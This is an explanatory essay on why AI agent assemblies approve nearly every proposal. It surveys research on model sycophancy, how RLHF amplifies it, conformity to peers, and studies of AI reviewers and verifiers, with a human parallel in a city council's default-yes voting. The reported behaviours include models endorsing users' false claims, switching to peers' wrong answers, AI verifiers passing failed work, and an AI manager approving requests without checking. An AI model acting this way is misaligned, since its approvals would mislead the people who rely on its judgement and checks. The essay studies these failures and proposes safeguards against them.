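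A second test is harder to interpret. The researchers simulated agents that always moved towards their partner's opinion, and most of them ended up strongly disagreeing with the claim. If opinions start out evenly spread, this rule should gather them near the middle of the scale, so the result may reflect how the simulation was set up.

Cau and colleagues had also changed their minds about sycophancy. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, they named it as one of the agents' two main characteristics. That version also reported that the evenly spread Llama groups agreed with both claims.

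The study cannot rule out a general tendency to say yes. The Mistral groups agreed that the ship was the same when given that claim, and that it was completely different when given that one, though both can't be true. They resisted partners who disagreed with the claim, so they weren't deferring to their partners, but they weren't judging the claim on its merits either. In an assembly, where the claim is a proposal, agents with this tendency might pass a law one day and its opposite the next, both by large majorities. The Llama groups in the later manuscript were more consistent, since they leaned towards the view that the ship was the same whichever wording they were given.

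The agents were also easy to persuade with bad arguments. A separate program classified about a fifth of the speakers' statements as logically fallacious. After hearing such a statement, Llama agents changed their opinion 65% to 79% of the time and Mistral agents 54% to 61%, depending on the version. These figures would be more informative alongside the rates for sound arguments, but they are a reason not to treat a change of opinion as proof of careful thought.

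Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, measured several of these influences separately. They had pairs of agents spend five rounds discussing twelve statements on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. After each round they asked the agents about the statement and its opposite. An agent with a settled view should give opposite answers, while one that tends to say yes will agree with both.

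The tendency to say yes was strong in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o and Grok, and reversed in Qwen. In most of the six models, the largest influence was the model's default view of the topic, roughly the answer it gave when asked alone. The partner's arguments generally came second, though they tended to matter more than the default view in GPT-4o and Grok.

This supports the idea that copies of one model can agree without deferring to each other, because they favour the same default view before discussion begins. But if that view is wrong, all the copies start with the same mistake. Brockers and colleagues call the pull towards the default view a bias, and they could shift that view by further training a model on strongly worded opinions, including misinformation.

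Convergence also depends on who talks to whom. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) repeated the ship debate among agents that could talk only to their neighbours in a network. Opinions converged more readily when the network linked agents who disagreed, and separate camps could survive when it mostly linked agents who already agreed. Members of a small assembly can usually all talk to one another, so their views will probably converge quickly, even on questions where a larger and more divided population would stay split.

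### What real agreement would leave in the records

If the members of an AI assembly really agree, and would have voted differently on worse proposals, their records should contain some withdrawn drafts, because authors will sometimes misjudge the others, hear an objection and give up. In the worked example, they held back about a third of their ideas. An agent will do some of this filtering in its own reasoning before it writes a draft, but its diary or planning notes may still mention ideas it dropped because it expected opposition. If authors never abandon anything, they either predict the others extremely well or have learned that everything passes.

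If the agreement is real, members should also **amend bills before the vote**. A member points out a problem, the author changes the text, and the member then supports the bill. The changes need to affect what the law does, such as who pays a tax or how long a penalty lasts. The dispute over Walton's 24.4% shows why an operator should record both the number of changes and what each one did. An assembly that approves every bill unchanged shows little evidence of scrutiny, though amendments are not conclusive, since legislatures in authoritarian states also amend some bills.

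Most importantly, if the agreement is real, members should reject proposals that conflict with their aims. Agents that want to stay alive should vote down a law that hands all their credits to its author, even if the author presents it politely and others have already voted for it. They should also reject at least one of two laws that contradict each other. Such proposals may never come up in a well-behaved assembly, so a record free of bad laws can't settle whether the members would reject them.

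## The case that members defer to the proposer or the group

Members can also vote almost unanimously without judging the proposal, if each supports it because its author wants it or because others have already backed it. In the Claude town, most of the roughly 325 votes in favour would then have repeated somebody else's opinion. Language models could plausibly vote this way because of how developers train them.

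### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Training on people's ratings of a model's answers is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this can lead a model to endorse people's mistakes:

1. A user states a false belief, and the model writes several answers. Some go along with the belief and others correct it.
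2. People compare the answers in pairs and pick the ones they prefer. They may favour agreement because it sounds more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. If people favoured agreement, agreement scores higher.
4. Further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

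The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose agreement over correction in 60% of comparisons. The odds that raters choose agreement are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward model scores agreement higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. With β at 1, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5, and it agrees 39% of the time. With β at 5, training multiplies those odds by 1.5 five times, and the model agrees 76% of the time, although the raters' preference is the same.

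The effect is small if the model almost never endorsed the belief initially. That fits Guo and colleagues' finding that models gave up answers they had given only some of the time more readily than answers they gave every time.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Training on approval therefore doesn't always teach sycophancy, and on most of these questions it would have taught the model to correct the user.

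This bias favours whatever view the user expresses, so the same reward model can favour agreeing with a user who supports a tax and with one who opposes it.

### From users to fellow agents

A proposal's author is usually another agent, not a user. But a language model receives everything as text, and the software may format another agent's message much like a user's. A model's tendency to endorse the view a user states in the prompt could therefore extend to other agents' proposals.

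It is hard to show that members defer to the proposer or the group. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied debates in which agents switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading other agents' responses. They suspected sycophancy and tried prompting agents to put correctness above agreement, but the harmful switches did not become rarer. The agents may have found bad arguments persuasive, or the habit of deferring may have been too strong for an instruction to remove. An instruction in the Claude town's prompt not to vote for everything also had little visible effect.

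Deference to the proposer differs from conformity to the majority. An agent that defers to the proposer supports a proposal even when it votes first or when most others are against. A conforming agent votes with the majority so far, so it helps defeat a proposal if the early votes go against it. Conformity can explain why votes are lopsided, but not why nearly all of them favour the proposal.

Something else has to tip the vote towards yes. It could be the proposal's merits, deference to its author, or a voting rule. In Emergence AI's towns, for example, the author automatically votes yes, so the first member to vote sees unanimous support if the tally is visible.

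### Six models and a user who is always wrong

The experiment by Kasprova and colleagues comes fairly close to testing deference towards an author, because it measures how often models endorse a claim somebody else made. They used six open models, two from the Llama family and four from the Qwen family, ranging in size from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question that was worded neutrally. Then a user claimed that a wrong answer was right, and each model judged the user correct or incorrect. In later rounds, each model saw the others' one-word verdicts and could change its own. The majority verdict after five rounds was the group's answer. The test used 250 questions in five subjects, from professional law to high school biology.

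They measured sycophancy in three ways:

- **Agreement rate** is how often a model endorses the user's wrong claim, across all questions.
- **Stance-change sycophancy** is how often it does so on questions where its own neutral answer differed from the user's.
- **Confident sycophancy** covers the same questions but averages the probability the model gives to agreeing, instead of counting each verdict as yes or no.

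Stance-change sycophancy comes closest to voting for a measure one privately rejects. Here "privately" means only that the model answered differently when nobody had suggested an answer, which an unsure model might do by chance. This sycophancy was rare when the models answered alone. Most models showed none in most subjects, but Qwen 14B showed it in several. Qwen 32B showed almost none, so model size predicted it poorly.

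Discussion made the groups less accurate. The smallest Llama model seemed to have the most influence, although it was among the weakest. When another model changed its verdict, the researchers credited the change to every model that had held the new verdict in the round before. By this measure, the small Llama accounted for 23% to 27% of each other model's changes, compared with 20% if all five peers had equal influence. This doesn't prove that the small Llama caused those changes, because the measure only counts matching verdicts.

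The researchers then labelled each agent's peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how each peer had behaved alone. The majority verdict's accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, and the smallest Llama's rose by 22. Kasprova and colleagues report on their conference poster that the group's sycophancy after discussion fell by 8.8 points. With the same labels, accuracy rose by 14 points on 15 new subjects.

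These gains are hard to interpret because the user was always wrong, so an agent that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. The agents were also told in the prompt that sycophantic peers tended to validate a user's "incorrect stance", which may have been a hint. Random labels generally reduced sycophancy too, though by less than the real ones, so part of the benefit probably came from the warning itself and part from knowing which peers to distrust. A test with users who were sometimes right would show whether the agents had become more discerning or just more negative. Operators should run such a test before labelling the members of an assembly, because the labels could also lead members to reject good proposals.

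### Following six wrong peers

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured conformity directly. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each one alone, then again after six other agents have all given the same wrong answer. The design follows Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer.

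In another version, the six agents first answer several other questions correctly, which gives the model a reason to trust them, and then all give a wrong answer. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly alone but then got wrong after the agents answered.

| Model | Six wrong peers | Six wrong peers who had been right before |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% |
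| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% |

These models kept most of their correct answers even when all six peers disagreed. Qwen2 7B, a much smaller model, lost 95.3% of its correct answers when six peers gave wrong ones. The difference matters for operators who use small models in assemblies to save money.

Weng and colleagues report their highest average rate, 47.2%, for a version in which the peers start out wrong and then give the right answer. They count a model's rejection of that answer as conformity, but rejecting a correct answer because its source was wrong before shows distrust. The two versions in the table are the relevant ones for an assembly.

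One dissenter among the six did not reliably help. It made Llama 3 70B much less likely to go wrong, but in the version with trusted peers it raised the rate at which Qwen2 72B went wrong from about 30% to about 40%. Asking the models to double-check their answers also had mixed results. With trusted peers, it cut Llama's rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

The researchers also asked the two models to explain answers that the group had apparently swayed. Llama's explanations acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen's did so in 7 of 260. An operator therefore can't reliably find out whether members deferred just by asking them.

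BenchForm's questions mostly have right answers, and the peers always answer first. Members of an assembly vote on proposals that may be neither right nor wrong, so others can sway them more easily. However, members may also vote before seeing anyone else's vote, which would reduce the group's influence on them.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Conformity can produce near-unanimity even when agents have no reason to prefer either option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) split groups of agents evenly between two meaningless options, labelled with letters such as k and z. The software then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others and their choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

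In groups of 50, the agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo ended up unanimous every time. Those on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The researchers found that one formula described nearly all the models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the exception. The probability that an agent chooses k is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. (It is unrelated to the β used in training.)

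Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses k with 60% probability, the same as k's current share, so the majority has no tendency to grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so k gains supporters, which makes the next agent even more likely to choose it.

For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.15 for ten agents and 3.45 for a thousand. The majority force weakened as groups grew. The largest groups that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. An assembly of ten is well below all these limits.

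*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the limit to how models read long lists. They can identify a strong majority in a list of any length, but they identify a narrow one less reliably as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had attributed the limit to the social setting, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length. If the list is the obstacle, displaying a running total would remove it, and much larger groups could conform to the majority.

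Öz notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) that the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) had no correct answer, no reward and no practical consequences. The agents had no reason to prefer either letter, so they lost nothing by following the others. The result shows that models can detect a majority and follow it, but not that they would do so against their own judgement.

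De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using options on which models do have preferences. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a term, h, to the formula to represent the model's own preference, so that P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]. A large enough majority can outweigh that preference.

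Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always settled on classifying people by gender self-identification rather than biological sex if they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 started out favouring biological sex, nearly every group kept that view. But groups running on the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first. Gemma groups could get stuck on the initial majority's view for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT groups for about 30%. The researchers call the stuck groups misaligned, by which they mean only that the group holds a view it would not have reached from an even start.

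Conformity can therefore keep a group almost unanimous behind a position that its members do not favour on their own, but only if a large majority already supports it. In an assembly, a few early voters could supply that majority, since the first three votes make a unanimous tally if they agree. The experiments did not test majorities that build up this way, starting from no votes.

### Models that lean against the statement

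If models had a general habit of saying yes, an assembly would approve most proposals even without social pressure. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, an effect that one estimate puts at about 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this habit and found that in English they tended to say no instead. Braun gave the models short legal texts and asked about each in several ways. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid.

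Judging by Braun's counts, the models seem to lean against the statement they are asked about, whereas Braun concludes that they lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. On the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "void", over the first in 37% of its answers to the neutral question. It rejected the first option in 58% of cases when asked whether it agreed with it, by answering "no", and in 57% when asked whether it disagreed, by answering "yes". The other four models also rejected the first option more often in both of these versions than in the neutral one.

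Part of this may come from the order of the options. The neutral question always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option would make the models look more favourable to it on that question. Braun used only legal texts and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Other studies have found mixed results. Brockers and colleagues found a strong tendency to agree in Llama and the opposite in Qwen. De Marzo and colleagues had to label their meaningless options with letters because models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No". Unlike in Braun's experiment, answering "Yes" there didn't commit the model to any claim.

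A bias toward "yes" shared by all models is therefore unlikely to explain a near-unanimous vote. But the models Braun tested had no author to please and no earlier votes to follow, so a model that readily rejects a statement about a contract clause might still support a colleague's proposal.

### Agreeing with a copy of oneself

Because every member of the Claude town ran on the same model, relying on another member's conclusion is a bit like relying on one's own notes, and may not count as deference.

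The comparison works only if the copies would have reached the same conclusion separately, and often they wouldn't. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Members of an assembly also have different roles and memories.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three small models on hard maths and science questions, in groups of ten identical copies. After answering alone, each copy read the others' reasoning and could revise its answer over two more rounds. In one comparison, each copy reviewed only its own work. In another, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tested whether extra text of any kind would lead them to change their answers.

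Copies influenced each other heavily. In the most extreme case, they adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and seeing two peers was enough to produce high conformity. On up to 32.3% of problems, at least one copy had found the right answer but the group voted for a wrong one. Discussion used two to three times as much computing as self-review and was no more accurate.

Some of this switching was reasonable, because a copy that sees eight others reach a different answer has grounds to suspect that it made a mistake. But its vote then repeats theirs, and the tally doesn't show this. The operator needs to know whether the agent would have voted the same way without seeing anyone else's view. If it would have, the members share a judgement, though not necessarily an independent one. Otherwise, the agent deferred, even if it deferred to a copy of itself.

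### Whether an assigned critic helps

Giving one member the job of disagreeing is an obvious remedy for deference, but it worked less well than real dissent when the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested it on people in experiments published in 2001. They compared groups in which somebody really held a minority view with groups in which somebody played devil's advocate. Real dissent led the others to produce more and better ideas. Role-played dissent could leave people thinking of new arguments for what they already believed.

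AI groups have done better with an assigned critic. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of AI agents that answer difficult medical questions in *Silence is Not Consensus*. In two existing systems, the agents settled on an answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of cases. The researchers added a critic, called a "catfish agent", that watches for hasty agreement and challenges the group, more forcefully when the others agree quickly and with little thought.

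On one set of questions, adding the critic raised accuracy from 36% to 50%. Among questions of medium difficulty, the share that the agents settled in silence fell from 21 of 34 to 6 of 35. The critic's tone and position both affected the results. Accuracy reached 45% with a critic that didn't adjust its tone, 44% with one that took part only in the team's discussion, and just 39% with one that advised only the moderator, the agent that makes the final decision.

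This does not contradict Nemeth, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their critic with an agent that disagreed without being told to. An assigned critic's disadvantage may also be smaller among AI agents. People may discount an objection when they know that somebody was told to make it, but an agent that isn't told about the role can't discount the objection for that reason.

The medical test also favoured the critic because it used questions that models usually get wrong. Teams without a critic were wrong 64% of the time, so persuading such a team to change its first answer is more likely to help than to harm. A critic would have more good decisions to disrupt in an assembly where most proposals are sensible.

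The Claude town already had an assigned critic in Anchor, and its agents still cast at most eight opposing votes. One difference is that the medical system required team members, on the hardest questions, to respond to the critic before their leader settled on an answer. In the town, the others could vote without answering Anchor, and voting closed at the sixth vote in favour whether or not Anchor had spoken. An operator who wants a critic to matter should hold the vote until the proposal's author has answered its objections. The operator should also check how often the critic objects to good proposals, since members have no reason to listen to a critic that objects to everything.

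## The case that nobody checked

The remaining possibility is that members vote yes out of habit, without examining the proposal or following anyone. This looks the same as deference in the voting record. One way to tell them apart is to have a member vote first on an anonymous draft, so that it has nobody to follow. Its support should weaken if it had been deferring, but it would still vote yes if it had been voting out of habit.

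### Why a member might not read

An agent that opens a proposal uses a step in its loop and fills part of the limited space its model has for text. In Emergence AI's towns, the agent's energy also kept falling while it read. Voting takes the same effort whether or not the agent has read the proposal.

Whether reading a proposal is worth the effort depends on how the other members vote. In a full town of ten, a proposal fails only if at least four of the nine voters oppose it. Suppose one proposal in ten would cost every agent 20 credits, and reading a proposal takes time worth one credit. An agent that could block bad proposals alone would save an average of two credits per proposal by reading. But if the other eight voters approve everything, its opposing vote changes nothing and it has wasted the time. Every agent faces the same choice, so a town where nobody reads can stay that way, even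 though all ten agents would gain if four of them read.

Members may also read less because they expect others to do it. Suppose each of the nine voters reads one proposal in ten, chosen at random. About 61% of proposals will have at least one reader, but fewer than 1% will have four or more, so the readers can almost never block a proposal with their own votes. If each voter reads half the proposals, about 75% will have four or more readers. A single reader can still make a difference by warning the others before they vote.

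Language models don't necessarily make this trade-off, but their training and instructions can have the same effect if they favour output over refusal. In Emergence AI's towns, an agent could gain Influence by getting a proposal accepted, but not by stopping a bad one.

### A council where silence counted as yes

The Los Angeles City Council's voting software records a "yes" for each of the 15 members unless they press a button to vote "no". Los Angeles Times reporters watched the rooms behind the chamber over several months and found that at least half the members held private meetings there during public sessions (*Automatic 'yes' votes allow time for back-room dealing at City Hall*, 2010). Tony Cardenas spent an hour and 50 minutes in a back room while the software recorded eleven "yes" votes for him. Herb Wesson was smoking in a courtyard when it recorded him as voting to create a foreclosure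 prevention programme.

Members had to be in the chamber to count as present, but the city's lawyers had defined the chamber to include the back rooms and bathrooms, reasoning that members could follow the meeting over loudspeakers. Five people who had recently been in those rooms with members told the reporters they never heard the speakers on.

The default was still in use in December 2022, according to Fox LA's *Protests erupt inside LA City Council chambers amid Kevin de León's attendance*. De León, who was facing widespread calls to resign, left the chamber, and the system counted him as a yes in a 13–0 vote. California Insider's *LA Council Meeting Again Devolves Into Chaos as Kevin de León Attends* (2022) quotes the council's rule that a member who votes neither way "will be deemed to have voted 'yes'". De León briefly came back and looked at the voting screen, apparently to check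 that his votes would count, so this yes was probably deliberate.

The council was almost always unanimous. Alexandar, in *Money and Power in the City of Angels*, counted 1,854 votes in the first seven months of 2009, and only 13 drew any dissent. That makes 99.3% unanimous, though the study's summary gives 99.993% because of an arithmetic error. L.A. Weekly found that 97.5% of 5,223 votes in 2011 were unanimous, and that members voted no 133 times in more than 75,000 opportunities, which puts the FOR share at about 99.8%, higher than the Claude town's.

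The software's contribution to this is less clear. Several members told the Los Angeles Times that they left only when they planned to vote yes. Eric Garcetti, then the council's president, said that committees had already worked out many of the issues and that accidental yes votes were rare. Alexandar doesn't mention the default and gives two other reasons. Most members shared an ideology, and council insiders said that a member who opposed a colleague's project could expect the colleague to retaliate.

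The council can also reject measures. The Los Angeles City Clerk's *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council* (2025) records a motion that failed 6–8 in October 2025. The Clerk also lists nine votes from one meeting in 2026. Eight were unanimous, including one that covered 13 items at once, and the other, on police vehicles for the Olympics, was 8–3. If the default is still in place, members can evidently override it when they care enough.

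The default clearly harms the record. A yes from a member who studied the item looks the same as a yes from one who was out of the room, so nobody can tell from the tally how many members paid attention.

The Claude town did not count an absent voter as a yes, so an agent actively cast each of the roughly 325 votes in favour. An agent can still vote without reading what it is voting on. Operators should keep this rule and record a missing vote as missing.

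### Relying on someone else's check

Los Angeles council members also relied on one person's work in 1997, when a resident named Chan Kou Wu appealed a $1,175 charge for clearing weeds from his lot. Only one member of the responsible committee, Richard Alarcon, came to the hearing. He decided that the charge should stand, and the full council agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council* (1997).

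Deferring to a colleague can be a sensible way to divide the work. The council voted 989 times in the two months the newspaper reviewed, and about a third of those votes concerned administrative matters, many of them routine. Fifteen people could not have studied every item. At least one member had heard Wu's appeal, so the others were deferring to somebody who knew the case. Deference becomes neglect when each member assumes that another has checked and none has.

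Members sometimes vote on a text they haven't received. Beckloff (2022), a tentative California court ruling, dealt with a complaint that a city had not shown the public a lease amendment before its council voted on it. The complaint depended on the council having received the amendment in advance. The judge found no proof of a violation, partly because the evidence showed that the council members had not seen the amendment either.

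Short meetings are weaker evidence of neglect. The LA Local found that the council in Inglewood, a city next to Los Angeles, unanimously approved all but three of 583 items during 2024 and most of 2025. Its meetings averaged 34 minutes, or less than four minutes per item. The mayor, James Butts, said members are expected to review the items beforehand. If they do, the short meetings are efficient. Members' notes or questions to city staff would be better evidence than meeting length.

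Voters in an AI assembly could rely too much on earlier software checks, such as the administrator's review in Emergence AI's towns or Rehm's trial runs. An agent that knows a proposal has passed such a check might assume that somebody has also judged its merits, so the ballot should state exactly what the check covered.

### AI-written code that gets little recorded review

Programmers face a similar problem with code written by AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the people who run the project can accept or decline. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

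*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by other agents. People therefore took part in recorded reviews of about 16% of all the requests. The true figure may be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that the projects' average acceptance rate for AI-written code ranged from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for Codex. These rates reflect the projects' final decisions, which people may have made, so they don't measure how often AI reviewers approve such code.

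When people do review such code, they may work harder than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. But more rounds don't guarantee a better check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites research in which people judged code by whether it was readable or looked plausible rather than whether it was correct. It also warns that studies using the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

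### AI verifiers that pass failed work

An AI reviewer may approve bad work even when it has all the evidence. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on websites and desktop computers. One task was to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart.

The researchers gave each verifier the task and a full record of the agent's screenshots and actions. The verifier labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers then compared these labels with the results of scripts that checked whether the agent had completed the task, counting partial successes as failures.

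The verifiers passed most of the successful attempts but also many of the failed ones, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call **agreement bias**. They also tried a remedy in which the verifier first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, describes what a good attempt would look like, and then judges the full record. The table shows the results for five of the 14 model versions they compared.

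| Verifier | Successes passed | Failures caught | Successes passed with remedy | Failures caught with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The social pressures in an assembly do not easily explain these mistakes. The verifiers saw no other votes, and their input left out text written by the agent, so the agent could not argue for its own work. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings plays a part, so a general tendency to approve may still be involved. Unlike members that never open a proposal, the verifiers had the record and still missed what was wrong with it.

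Agreement bias of this size would not by itself explain a 98% FOR share. The most lenient verifiers in the table passed 96% of successful attempts, so even if every attempt had succeeded, their approval rate would have been slightly below the Claude town's. If one in five attempts failed, Gemini 2.5 Lite would approve about 90% of all attempts. The comparison is rough, because laws, unlike tasks, may not have a definite goal, and because none of the 14 verifiers was a Claude model.

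Newer models may catch more failures, as GPT-5 did. But the bias was worse when the agent was strong relative to its verifier, and using a verifier from a different model family didn't remove it. Upgrading every member of an assembly improves the authors as well as the voters, so the better voters may face flaws that are harder to spot.

### An AI manager who said yes eight times in nine

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost money in its first months, partly because Claudius gave too many discounts. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and one of Cash's rules was that it had to approve all financial decisions.

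Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop revenue. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

The approval rate doesn't show how carefully Cash checked requests, because some of them may have deserved approval. A proposed onion deal is better evidence. An employee asked the shop to agree on a fixed price for a large quantity of onions ahead of time instead of in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Cash had the authority to stop the deal and accepted the objection at once, but had not looked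 for a legal problem.

Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. It also suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which would make Cash's leniency closer to sycophancy than to neglect. The two can occur together, since an agent inclined to approve requests has little reason to look for problems with them.

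Requiring a procedure worked better than adding an approver. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. An operator could likewise require members of an assembly to complete a specific check before voting, such as calculating what a tax would cost each agent.

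### What scrutiny leaves in the records

If members have to use a tool to read a proposal, the logs should show whether each one opened the text before voting. A member that never opened it can't have examined the wording, although it may have learned the gist from a conversation. If the software puts the full text in every member's prompt, the logs can't distinguish careful members from careless ones, because the text may have had no effect on a member's vote.

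Questions about a proposal's content are better evidence that a member has thought about it. A member that had thought about the Claude town's inaction tax might ask who decides that an agent is stagnant, or what happens to one that can't pay, whereas "How will we measure success?" would suit almost any proposal. An operator can test whether comments are specific by removing the titles, shuffling the comments from ten proposals and asking a reader to match each comment to its proposal. If the reader is right only about one time in ten, the comments contain nothing specific to their proposals.

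Requests for changes show even more, especially when a member makes its vote depend on the answer. The operator should therefore record any change to the text and how the member voted after the author replied. A member that raises a serious objection, gets no reply and votes yes anyway has found a problem but hasn't acted on it.

Reasons that differ between proposals are also some evidence that a member checked them. A member that supports a tax, a trust score and a research rule because each "strengthens the community" has given no sign that it read any of them. Specific reasons are more convincing, but a model can also produce those by picking details out of the text to support a decision it has already made.

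Well-written reasons are weak evidence of scrutiny. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so if it states its vote first, the reasons that follow can't have influenced that vote. Asking for the reasons first helps only a little. When Andrade and colleagues had verifiers reason step by step before giving a verdict, the share of failures they caught rose from 44% to 47% on the website tasks and from 60% to 63% on the desktop tasks. The verifiers often wrote reasoning that defended their mistakes. In one case, a verifier endorsed an agent's answer that nothing in the record supported.

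Describing a good attempt before seeing the actual one helped far more, raising the shares to 71% and 81%. An assembly could borrow the method by having each member list, before seeing the draft, what a sound law on the subject would need. The operator could then compare each list with the draft and the vote, and question any member that asked for a spending limit but approved a law without one. The method has so far been tested on computer tasks, not legislation. It also made the verifiers reject more good work, so an operator should expect some sound proposals to fail.

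## Whether AI assemblies can say no

Language models can reject proposals. In Rehm's simulated fishery, agents rejected about three laws in four, and agents running on the version of Claude just before the Claude town's rejected more than four in five. If models approved everything, we could learn nothing about the town's proposals from its 98% approval rate. Since they don't, high approval must depend partly on what the members vote on and the rules they vote under.

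### Five agents, one lake and 2,171 laws

Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round, for up to twelve rounds. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game. The fish left in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity.

Rehm varied that capacity. With plenty of fish, the lake holds 100 units, so the agents can take 50 per round indefinitely and need only 35. Under mild scarcity, the capacity shrinks to 65, and all five agents can survive if they save early. Under fatal scarcity, it shrinks to 56, which yields 28 units per round, enough to feed only four.

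The passage rate was 24% overall and varied little with scarcity. It was 27% with plenty of fish, 23% under mild scarcity and 24% under fatal scarcity. It varied far more between models. The last column of the table covers extra runs under fatal scarcity, in which the models reasoned at length before answering. The numbers of enacted laws are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Laws proposed | Laws enacted | Passage rate | Passage rate with extended reasoning |
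|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64 | 51 | 80% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 131 | 80 | 61% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 226 | 101 | 45% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 316 | 67 | 21% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 543 | 93 | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 431 | 70 | 16% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 451 | 69 | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9 | 0 | 0% | 76% |

The Claude town ran on Sonnet 4.6, the successor to Sonnet 4.5. A law in the fishery needed three of five votes to pass, so a rejected law had at most two in favour. If all five members voted on every law, at most about half of the votes in the Sonnet 4.5 groups were in favour. Copies of a Claude model evidently can and often do disagree with a proposal.

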